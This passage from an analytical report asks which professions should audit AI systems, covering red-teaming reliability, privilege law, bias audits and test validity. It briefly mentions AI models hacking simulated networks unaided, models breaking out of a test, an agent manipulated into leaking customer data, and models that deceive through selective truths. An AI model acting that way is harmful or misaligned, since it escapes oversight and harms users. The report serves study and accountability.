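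A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. One repeatable success proves that a weakness exists, however the testers found it, whereas a clean result shows only that a particular team did not find one with the time and access it had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that a failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

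### Whether another team would find the same problems

Feffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on scope, methods or reporting. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers described six or seven months of testing before release. Some testers short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. The researchers warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". Yet in all six exercises, red teams found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

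More recent work has begun to measure the inconsistency. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking AI model 45 versions of its instructions and kept the attack method the same. The model ran 22,500 attacks on five target models, including itself. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The examples came from particular organisations' instructions, so other features of those instructions may explain part of the gap.

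The researchers varied the wording of the risk more directly. Against one well-defended model, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but about 5% when they named something more specific. Naming a severe harm tended to trigger a refusal. A developer could therefore lower its published success rate, even unintentionally, by asking testers to focus on the most severe harms. The researchers conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions used.

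Whether an AI attack succeeds also depends partly on luck. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had each of four AI models attack the same deliberately vulnerable computer 100 times. The weakest model broke into all three of the computer's services in 25 runs, and the best did so in 85. A tester who ran the weakest model five times would have a 24% chance of never seeing it break into all three, and earlier studies typically reported between one and ten runs. The models are old and their success rates are out of date, but newer models can also vary from run to run.

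### Who claims the work

Penetration-testing firms are the most obvious candidates to audit AI, since they already sell authorised attacks on software. Bug-bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd let companies reward outsiders who report flaws. A bounty can attract many people with different skills, but they choose what to look for, so a lack of reports may mean only that the reward was too small. Security firms also work on frontier models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the firm's tests of how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, which overlap with the work of model evaluators.

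Professional bodies are turning this experience into credentials. In July 2026 CREST, an international non-profit organisation that accredits cybersecurity firms, opened an accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing, which covers how a firm uses AI in its own work. Simpson (2026) cites CREST research in which 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI and 85% expected clients to demand more transparency about it. CREST benefits from these findings because it sells accreditation to meet that demand. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten accredited firms.

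In August, CREST added an accreditation for firms that test clients' AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Assessors look at a firm's expertise, methods, tools and standards of evidence. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, the standard covers a model and the data, tools and software around it. Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. A group such as METR would therefore have to qualify as a penetration tester to get the AI credential. In Abbott's terms, CREST is treating AI testing as an extension of territory its members already hold, although firms can still sell AI testing without CREST's approval.

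OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, publishes *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to help buyers recognise superficial services that only try jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists some of the warning signs, including promises of complete coverage and stock attacks presented as original work. Good vendors provide reproducible results and have a person verify serious findings.

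OWASP wants red teaming to cover much more than break-ins. Its *Red Teaming* lists hallucinations and emergent behaviours among the risks that AI introduces, and OWASP is developing a standard red-teaming method that also addresses bias and user trust. *Organization Matters* (2025) observes that the boundaries between red teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation have blurred. Bias auditors and social scientists could reasonably see the wider definition of red teaming as a claim to their work.

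### Cheap attacks and scarce judgement

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50, but notes that the model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

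If a firm can run an attack for less than an hour of a specialist's time, it no longer needs many specialists to run attacks. It still needs someone to decide what the AI should attack, whether the test resembles the client's real situation and what the results mean. The AI Security Institute used penetration testers for this kind of work. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute thanking SpecterOps for designing and building simulated networks for its research.

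Erdem's experiment shows how easily someone can misread automated results. Anthropic's service was overloaded during the tests, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs by its model Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier draft of the paper reported the error messages as safety refusals. Erdem found the mistake by going back through the full logs.

AI systems may take over some of this judgement too, since they already grade attacks and can suggest what to test. The change may come faster for networks than for chatbots, because a program can check whether an attacker reached a protected file, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people still routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. Automation helps criminals as well as testers. As each attempt gets cheaper, attackers can make more of them, so a clean result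 from last year becomes weaker evidence of security even if the client has changed nothing.

### Harm without an attacker

Thinking like an attacker works well when someone wants to misuse a model, steal it or manipulate an agent. Testers can usually tell whether they obtained the forbidden help, copied the model's files or received a refund they weren't owed. They also follow an attack through the whole system, so they can find a weakness in the payment software that a test of the model alone would miss. They can also treat the AI itself as the attacker. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, no criminal was directing them, but a tester could have examined the same barriers by asking what a capable agent inside them might do.

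Many other harms involve no attacker. A hiring tool can reject qualified women while everyone uses it as intended. Junior doctors who rely on an AI system may lose the ability to notice its mistakes, and a two-week engagement is far too short to measure the change. Testers can also write prompts about bias or misinformation, but then they need a defensible definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published study and judged that answering only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most company employees who do this testing have limited knowledge of law, ethics, language and culture.

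Red teams also have little control over what managers do with their findings. All six exercises in the 2024 review uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers proposed or adopted other safeguards, but often published too little for outsiders to judge whether these worked. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked. They add that an external team willing to do so often cannot make the company comply.

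## Lawyers: compliance, liability and privilege

Lawyers ask what a company owes to other people and what will happen if it fails them. When the retailer's refund agent revealed a customer's address, the security testers graded the finding medium, because an attacker could reach only one person at a time. A lawyer would call it a personal data breach. If it happened to a real customer, the retailer might have to tell the regulator within 72 hours, and the customer could seek compensation. The false refunds would cost more, but they may worry the retailer's lawyer less because only the retailer would lose money.

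American lawyers can also offer a good chance of keeping an assessment's findings out of court, which accountants, engineers and testers mostly cannot.

### Turning a legal duty into a test

Lawyers assessing an AI system identify the legal duties that apply, turn them into measurable criteria, direct the experts who do the measuring, and advise on remedies. One rare public example involves Upstart, an online lender that uses an AI model to judge borrowers. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model for fairness under an agreement with two advocacy groups. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of the firm's four reports, sets out the law from which it derived its tests.

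American lending law forbids lenders to treat people differently because of their race. Under a doctrine called disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral could also be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group without a good business reason, or if a less discriminatory policy would have served the lender equally well. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) summarises the monitor's findings.

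| Legal question | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use race indirectly? | Look for inputs that act as close proxies for race | No evidence of close proxies |
| Does the model disadvantage a protected group? | Compare prices and approval rates | No disparities in prices, but lower approval rates for Black applicants |
| Would a fairer model serve the lender as well? | Build alternatives and compare them | The monitor proposed one, and Upstart declined to adopt it |

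Racial disparities in approval rates do not by themselves "demonstrate a fair lending violation", Upstart's monitor wrote in one of its reports, according to American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The legal answer also depends on whether less discriminatory alternatives were available, whereas a bias auditor under New York's Local Law 144 could have stopped at the approval rates.

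Suppose a lender could switch to a model that would approve 33% of Black applicants instead of 28%, but would raise the share of all borrowers who default from 4.0% to 4.2%. A data scientist can estimate these figures, but whether the lender must accept the extra defaults is a legal question. A lawyer can argue it from earlier cases, though few of them involve a choice between two statistical models.

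Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. The monitor, Relman Colfax, also had trouble keeping up with changes to the model. It had identified a probable fairer alternative by September 2022, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the method to its current and future models instead of adopting that alternative.

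### Lawyers and data scientists in one firm

Lawyers and data scientists jointly led the law firm BNH.AI, later renamed Luminos.Law. The firm audited AI systems, ran red-teaming exercises and wrote its own software, including a bias calculator that uses thresholds from legal precedent. The firm's co-founder Andrew Burt called these thresholds "the floor" in IAPP's *Luminos.AI wants to take on your AI management woes* and said clients could add methods from current research.

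Burt wanted to sell the software more widely and needed outside investors' money to hire developers. Professional rules do not let law firms raise money that way, as Reuters explained in *New AI legal risk company Luminos.AI spins off*. So in 2024 he spun off a separate company, Luminos.AI, with $1.7 million of investment. The Washington law firm ZwillGen then bought Luminos.Law, taking on its lawyers, data scientists and "proprietary processes", as Bloomberg Law reported in *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025).

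The two businesses still work together. ZwillGen sells a package that combines its legal advice with LuminosAI's software, and describes another LuminosAI product as a testing tool "solely focused on detecting AI liabilities". Such a tool is useful to a company that fears lawsuits, but it could miss dangers that no existing law covers.

Ownership rules may also affect whether data scientists work beside lawyers or under them. *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) studied online job adverts from 2014 to 2020 in the United States, where lawyers protect their work closely, and in Britain, where some law firms can have owners who are not lawyers. The evidence supported the theory that a protective profession keeps digital tasks for itself or gives them to subordinates such as paralegals, while a less protective one shares them with other professionals as equals. Digital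 skills also earned a smaller pay premium where lawyers were more protective. Because the data came from job adverts, they show what employers wanted but not who ended up doing the work.

### How an accountant came under a lawyer's privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. The client's opponents usually cannot obtain them, even by court order. The American rule on when the privilege extends to other experts comes from the case of Kovel, a former tax agent who worked for a law firm. He refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients had said to him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

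An appeals court set the sentence aside. In the court's opinion in *United States v. Kovel*, Friendly (1961) compared an accountant to an interpreter. A client who speaks only a foreign language can use an interpreter without losing the privilege, and accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers. But he wrote that lawyers could not create a privilege "simply by placing accountants, scientists or investigators on their payrolls". If the client wants the accountant's own advice, the privilege does not apply. The record did not show why the client had been talking to Kovel, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether those conversations were privileged.

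Most courts have since dropped the comparison with interpreters and now ask whether the expert was "nearly indispensable" to the lawyer's advice, according to McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025).

Under Friendly's rule, a client's conversation with an accountant may be privileged if the client went to a lawyer first and the lawyer brought in the accountant, but not if the client went straight to the accountant. A company that wants its AI tested in confidence therefore has a reason to let its lawyers hire the testers, even if the testers would do the same work either way. In Abbott's terms, privilege encourages the testers' subordination to lawyers. Accountants have had a limited privilege of their own since 1998, but it covers only tax advice and does not apply in criminal matters, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

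### Why Capital One had to hand over its report

American law also protects work product, meaning documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Capital One relied on this protection after a data breach in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate such incidents. Days after confirming the breach, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton and signed a new agreement that put Mandiant under the lawyers' direction.

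In June 2020, the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing the bank (*In re Capital One*). To withhold the report, the bank had to show that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report otherwise. Capital One met the first condition but not the second, because its new agreement with Mandiant covered the same services as the old one. The bank had paid Mandiant's retainer from a budget for "business critical" expenses, and the report had gone to about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

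Capital One objected that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping a security firm on retainer. The judge replied that they could protect their documents by using different vendors, different investigation teams or a different scope of work.

In 2021 another court ordered the release of a security firm's report on a breach at the law firm Clark Hill. Alston & Bird (2021) explains that the court read *Kovel* narrowly and decided that Clark Hill had really wanted cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice. Courts could apply the same reasoning to many AI assessments, since the client usually wants to know how to fix the system.

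### Privileged bias tests at Workday

A 2026 ruling was more favorable to a company that had tested its AI. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and never got past screening. He is suing Workday for discrimination, and he and the other plaintiffs asked for the code, data and results of its bias tests. They argued that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code.

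In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that all of this material was privileged. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the tests were for legal advice, not business use, and that the company had not given the data to a regulator. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, she accepted that raw data is not privileged but found that a lawyer's choice of what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. The district judge let the ruling stand in June.

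Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from applicants who accuse it of discrimination.

To run their own tests, the plaintiffs would need applicants' data. Beeler found that Workday did not control its customers' data and so did not have to produce it. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

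The ruling does not bind other courts, and Workday could lose the privilege if it used the tests to argue that its tools are fair. In *AI Governance*, Favro contrasts the ruling with one in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the court rejected a party's argument that a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs was privileged. The court treated the spreadsheet as a business document, and Favro thinks the lawyers played either no part in making it or an unnecessary one.

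Law firms have given advice based on the Workday ruling. Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies have lawyers direct bias testing. Houston Harbaugh, writing for lawyers who defend employers and vendors, adds that clients should keep privileged tests separate from those they run to satisfy a regulator.

This separation protects the client, but it makes published results less informative. Suppose a vendor privately tests its tool on five customers' data, and each test has an independent 50% chance of producing an impact ratio above 0.80. There is a 97% chance that at least one will, and the vendor could then volunteer that customer's data for a public audit.

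### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Confidentiality can make a company more willing to look for faults. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully. If it does, claims over its past use will cost the vendor $4 million and claims over future use another $6 million. A test would let the vendor fix the tool and avoid the future claims. But if applicants could obtain the results, the past claims would be easier to prove and would cost $12 million instead of $4 million.

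| Vendor's choice | Expected cost of claims |
|---|---|
| Do not test | 30% × $10 million = $3 million |
| Test, and applicants can obtain the results | 30% × $12 million = $3.6 million |
| Test under privilege | 30% × $4 million = $1.2 million |

With these invented figures, the vendor tests only if the results are privileged. Whether applicants benefit depends on what the vendor does next. If a repair costs $8 million and the vendor expects $6 million in future claims, it would save money by not repairing the tool. Applicants who had seen the results could bring stronger claims, which might make the repair cheaper than the lawsuits.

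Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that lawyers' efforts to keep information confidential can make security problems less likely to be fixed. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found that lawyers often told security firms not to recommend improvements and restricted their direct contact with the client. Lawyers also insisted on using firms that knew little about the client's network, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

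The interviews cannot show how often this happens, and nobody has done a comparable study of AI assessments. But an AI developer's lawyers would have the same reasons to limit written findings. Engineers who never receive a report may repeat the mistake, and an outside auditor will have less to examine.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the materials from an investigation whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis. In AI, this approach would let a company hire testers directly without giving up confidentiality, and the public would still learn some of what the testers found.

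Even a thorough privileged assessment cannot assure the public while it stays secret. A company's lawyer owes loyalty to the company and normally cannot publish a finding against its wishes. American professional rules generally allow disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but the possibility that a model could help somebody cause a disaster may not meet that standard.

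Lawyers can also take roles other than advocate. Relman Colfax published its findings about Upstart, including the disagreement, because the parties had appointed it independent monitor. The terms of an appointment can therefore matter more to the public than whether the assessor is a lawyer.

### Judging "substantial compliance"

From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to report whether large frontier developers have "substantially complied" with its AI safety law. Suppose a developer has promised that before releasing any substantially modified model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. It tests a model in March, trains it for two more weeks and releases it in April without repeating the tests.

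A lawyer can interpret "substantially modified", but needs an engineer to explain what the extra training changed. A model evaluator can judge whether the March results still apply, and an accountant can find out who approved the release. Someone then has to decide whether the lapse was so serious that the company did not substantially comply. Counting the duties met would not settle this, because a company could meet 19 out of 20 and miss the most important one.

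The final judgement is partly legal, because it depends on the purpose of the law, but non-lawyers can make it too. American accountants already examine whether companies comply with particular laws. Their standards require them to state that the examination is not a legal determination. The reader gets an informed opinion on compliance, but a court can still disagree with it.

Neither lawyers nor technical staff could do this audit well alone. Lawyers would have to take the evaluator's word that the March tests were still good enough. Evaluators might excuse a breach of the testing requirement because they thought the model was safe. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. The firm suggests developers consider auditors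 with a background in cybersecurity, SOC 2 or algorithmic auditing, and does not mention law firms as candidates.

Privilege could complicate these audits too. A developer might have its lawyers commission a confidential practice audit that finds serious problems before the official audit. Illinois gives the official auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. But showing privileged advice to an outside auditor usually waives attorney-client privilege, although work-product protection often survives. The developer's lawyers would therefore have a reason to argue that the auditor does not need the practice audit's results, even if those results are the best evidence of what is wrong with the model.

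## Social scientists: harm in context and the validity of tests

Social scientists study how people and institutions use an AI system and what happens to them as a result. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get a protection order against her husband, and it answers correctly. That evening he checks her phone and finds the conversation. The chatbot worked as its developer intended, nobody attacked it, and it may have broken no law. A sociologist would still count this as an AI harm. Testing the model on its own would not reveal it, because the harm also depends on the abusive marriage and the husband's access to her phone.

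Social scientists also argue that much AI testing is poor measurement. They have spent decades trying to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they try to measure a model's "toxicity" or "deception".

### Assessing a chatbot for survivors of abuse

In an algorithmic impact assessment, researchers try to find out whom an AI system will affect and how, preferably before anyone deploys it. Some assessors compare the system's performance across groups, but social scientists often start by talking to the people concerned. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) from Data & Society, an American research institute, explains how government staff can do this. Staff identify the groups that the system could affect and approach community organisations that can reach them. They hold a 90-minute session on how AI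 works, then an hour's discussion of the particular system, and report the participants' concerns. The budget should cover interpreters, childcare and payments to participants.

Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes a completed assessment of Zuzi, a chatbot that the South African non-profit Kwanele had built on a version of GPT-4 to help survivors of gender-based violence get legal assistance. Between November 2023 and February 2024, researchers held two workshops of two hours each with 27 participants, including six survivors, eight social workers and service providers, and two police officers. In the first workshop, participants imagined how a fictional survivor, "T", might use the chatbot and what could go wrong. In the second, they tried Zuzi themselves and wrote scenarios and prompts to expose its faults.

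The chatbot Zuzi repeated itself, misunderstood slang and asked for users' location after telling them not to share personal details. A software tester could have found these faults. Participants also warned that an abuser might notice someone using the phone more, and that "talk to someone you trust" was useless advice for a person with nobody to trust. One person felt retraumatised by questions that resembled a police interrogation, though others found the chatbot comforting. Some doubted that AI should be used for this work at all.

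Kwanele mainly wanted feedback that would improve the chatbot's performance. It committed to modest changes, such as better definitions of abuse and consent, but made no formal changes during the assessment. Many of the harms were also predictions, so the workshops could not establish how often they would occur.

### Who may contest the result

Even a well-run assessment may change little if the people it consults have no power over the decision. San José, California, mounted cameras on a vehicle to train software to recognise potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles in which people were living. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) report that many residents feared the city would use the system to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* put the project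 on its front page. The city then shifted its focus to road safety, which residents had named as a priority. Young and Kneese, who work for the institute that ran the assessment, credit the newspaper more than the assessment for this change.

The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) later reported how well the system identified potholes. Even if that figure is correct, residents could not learn from it what officials would do with a photograph of somebody's home. It is also unclear how much the project's scope changed, because Dorsey's *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the city was trying to clear from its roads.

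Officials can also consult people without recording their main objection. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county held six community meetings about the project, and its evaluation describes a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families. Critics of the tool asked the more basic question of whether officials should treat poverty as a sign of risk. The official process replaced this with the question of whether the data predicted outcomes, which a statistician could answer.

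Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, recommends that audit laws give people a way to query or challenge an audit's result. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting and combining people's reports of harm after an AI system is released. A single report can reveal a new kind of harm, but a regulator or developer is more likely to act on a pattern across many reports.

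### Turning "toxicity" into a number

In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, adapt a political science framework to AI evaluation. The framework separates four things that evaluators often conflate. Their main example is text that demeans social groups, one part of what people mean by "toxicity".

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
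| Broad concept | All the meanings people attach to the idea | Any text that demeans any social group |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, with observable signs | Text comparing women, people over 40 or disabled people to animals, objects or diseases |
| Instrument | A procedure for detecting and counting the signs | Guidelines for trained annotators and a rule for adding up their counts |
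| Measurements | The results for a particular sample | 14 occurrences in 1,000 answers |

Once the definition is explicit, people who know nothing about machine learning can criticize it. A disabled person might point out that it omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Checking whether the annotators apply the definition correctly requires different expertise.

Developers often don't define what a test is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues criticise StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, for going almost directly from a loose idea to test items. The crowdworkers who helped create these tests had to decide for themselves what counted as a stereotype, and they could disagree about whether a true generalisation was one.

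Researchers then look for evidence that the instrument is valid, meaning that it measures what they intend. They can compare its results with those from a measure of hostile text. If the two sets of results are almost identical, the instrument may be detecting hostility in general. They also consider the effects of using the results. A filter based on the instrument might block a disabled person's request for help writing about their own life.

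Suppose a developer counts only slurs and insults, and finds them in 100 of 10,000 answers, a rate of 1.0% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%). Another 300 answers demean people politely, for example by describing older workers as a burden. The developer retrains the model and the measured rate falls by 90%, to 0.1%. If the polite answers are as common as before, the true rate of demeaning answers has fallen only from 4.0% to 3.1%. A larger sample would make the measured rate more precise, but the count would still leave out the polite answers.

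"Deception" is at least as hard to define. An evaluator who counts every false statement will include honest mistakes. One who counts a false statement only when the model's written reasoning contains the truth will miss deception by models that don't write out their reasoning. Neither would catch a model that misleads people by choosing which true facts to mention. Two evaluators could therefore publish very different deception rates for the same model without either one miscalculating.

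### When people use the system

A valid measure of what a model can do alone may be a poor guide to what happens when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to use either a chatbot or another source of help with ten medical scenarios. The models did well on their own, but people using them did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

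According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out important information, while the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Existing benchmarks and simulated users did not predict these problems. The experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, so its results don't show how well people do with current chatbots. But showing that the gap has closed requires testing the new model with people, not just reporting a higher exam score.

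### Industrial psychologists and hiring tests

Industrial psychologists, known in Britain as occupational psychologists, have a stronger claim to audit AI than other social scientists because employers have long hired them to design and validate tests for job applicants. The US Supreme Court gave this work legal importance in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) by ruling that tests which disproportionately excluded Black workers had to be related to the job. Under federal guidelines issued in 1978, employers could demonstrate this by showing that scores predicted performance, that the test resembled the work, or that it measured a trait the job required.

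Suppose an employer uses AI to score video interviews. A psychologist would analyse what the job involves, check whether the same person gets similar scores on different days, and compare applicants' scores with their later performance. New York's bias-audit law does not require any of these steps.

The comparison with performance is difficult because the employer can observe only the people it hired. If they all had high scores, the narrow range makes the tool look less useful than it is. Let r be the correlation between scores and performance among the people hired, and let u be the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. A standard correction estimates the correlation among all applicants as

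u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

If r is 0.20 and u is 2, the estimate is 0.38. The correction assumes that scores and performance have the same straight-line relationship among rejected applicants, whom nobody has seen at work, as among those hired. Performance is also often measured by a manager's rating. If managers underrate women, a tool that underrates them too will look more accurate than a fair one.

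This expertise transfers well to auditing AI that ranks people for jobs or promotions, but it does little to qualify psychologists to audit a refund agent or a frontier model. Some psychologists also design hiring and promotion tests, so an employer still has to find one who is independent of the vendor.

### Inside New York's market for bias audits

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) studied that market in *Auditing Work* by interviewing 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. At least seven had a background in data science, and only one listed occupational psychology. The sample is too small to establish each occupation's share of the work, but it shows that auditors did not need to be psychologists, even though psychologists had an established claim to the field.

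The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor does. Some prepared a client's data for an audit, some carried out the audit, some also advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that an audit had been done properly. Two who prepared clients' data refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Another argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Some employers used another department of the same company as their "independent" auditor. Two interviewees said wider consulting work paid better than audits.

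Access to data was a constant problem. The law applies to the employer, but the vendor often holds the data, and some auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements between the two. One described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor, and also said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily choose records that produced "stellar results". Auditors sometimes inferred race or gender from names, although the rules prohibited this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. An impact ratio based on that assumption would be meaningless, and a job applicant could not tell that from the published table.

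The interviewee who complained about sampling also objected to the statistics. Auditors traditionally choose which groups to compare before they see the data, whereas New York compares every group with whichever one did best, which is partly a matter of luck. If seven groups of 50 applicants each had a true selection rate of 30%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 39% and the lowest about 21%. The lowest impact ratio would then be around 0.55, even though the true rates were equal.

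Job applicants had little influence on any of this. One interviewee, who helped companies prepare for audits, cared about candidates but did not think the firm had to satisfy their needs as well as the client's. Groves and colleagues did not interview applicants or observe audits, so they cannot say how common the bad practices were, but they show how much an auditor has to negotiate before calculating anything.

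### A weak claim to the work

Most social scientists have no licence that would exclude competitors. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but does not reserve the task for social scientists. In *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues found that practitioners saw qualitative methods and social science mainly as a way to fill gaps in technical work. The ACLU of Florida recommends including social scientists on audit teams, along with lawyers and policy researchers.

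Wallach and colleagues weaken the claim further by telling developers that they can use the measurement framework without consulting a social scientist, although they advise consulting one when the stakes are high. This makes the framework easier to adopt, but it also lets data scientists take over the method and keep the work.

Social scientists' findings are also hard to sell as a verdict. The workshops on Zuzi produced praise, complaints and doubts about the whole project, with no obvious rule for turning these into a pass or a fail. In Abbott's terms, social scientists can diagnose a problem but often lack a treatment that the client wants. A developer can act on a finding that its chatbot misunderstands slang, but is unlikely to pay for advice not to build it.

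Critics can also object that the work is slow and that another team might reach different conclusions. The Zuzi assessment took about four months, although the workshops lasted only four hours. Defining a concept properly also takes a lot of work. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help by having OpenAI's o3 draft definitions of hate-based rhetoric and "digital empathy". For hate-based rhetoric, an expert gave the AI drafts 3 out of 5 for making fine distinctions, compared with 1 for a version adapted from published research, but gave all three versions 1 for clarity. Only one expert judged each concept, and both were co-authors, so this is weak evidence about quality, but it does suggest that AI can supply a first draft for people to correct.

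Findings from slow research can also stay useful longer than test scores. A new model may make last year's benchmark useless, but an abuser can still read a victim's conversation on a shared phone, whichever model wrote the answers.

Some of the methods are easy to repeat. Another team could run the medical experiment with new models and the same scenarios. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field trial in which some child-protection teams could see an algorithm's risk score and others could not, a design that researchers could use elsewhere. Workshops vary more, but a fixed structure makes them easier to repeat. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues had 16 queer community members examine four AI systems using the same worksheets and categories of harm. In all four cases, they traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected data. Another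 group could use the same worksheets and compare its answers. Technical testers also struggle with consistency, since red teams' results can change with the wording of their instructions.

The objection is strongest when a workshop finds nothing. If 5% of survivors would recognise a particular danger, a random group of six would have a 26% chance of including one who did, and a group of 59 would have a 95% chance. Kwanele's participants came from its own community rather than a random sample, both workshops were in English, and the researchers did not consult children or rural survivors outside Kwanele's network. Repeating the workshops with the same kinds of people would make the findings look more reliable without revealing what the missing groups knew.

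## Laws and credentials that decide who may audit

Lawmakers influence who audits AI mainly through the tasks they require and the proof of competence they accept. A law that requires an assessment of internal controls suits accountants, while one that requires tests for dangerous capabilities suits model evaluators. Most AI laws and agreements don't reserve audits for a named occupation, so developers, regulators and eventually courts have to decide what experience qualifies someone to audit.

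### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the third American state to pass a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins calls a self-described policy commitment.

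The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI companies to hire an independent third party for an audit every year from 1 January 2028. The rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. Under that section, a developer must

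- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model;
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The required audit does not cover the duties to report safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections. The auditor would look at incidents only through the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

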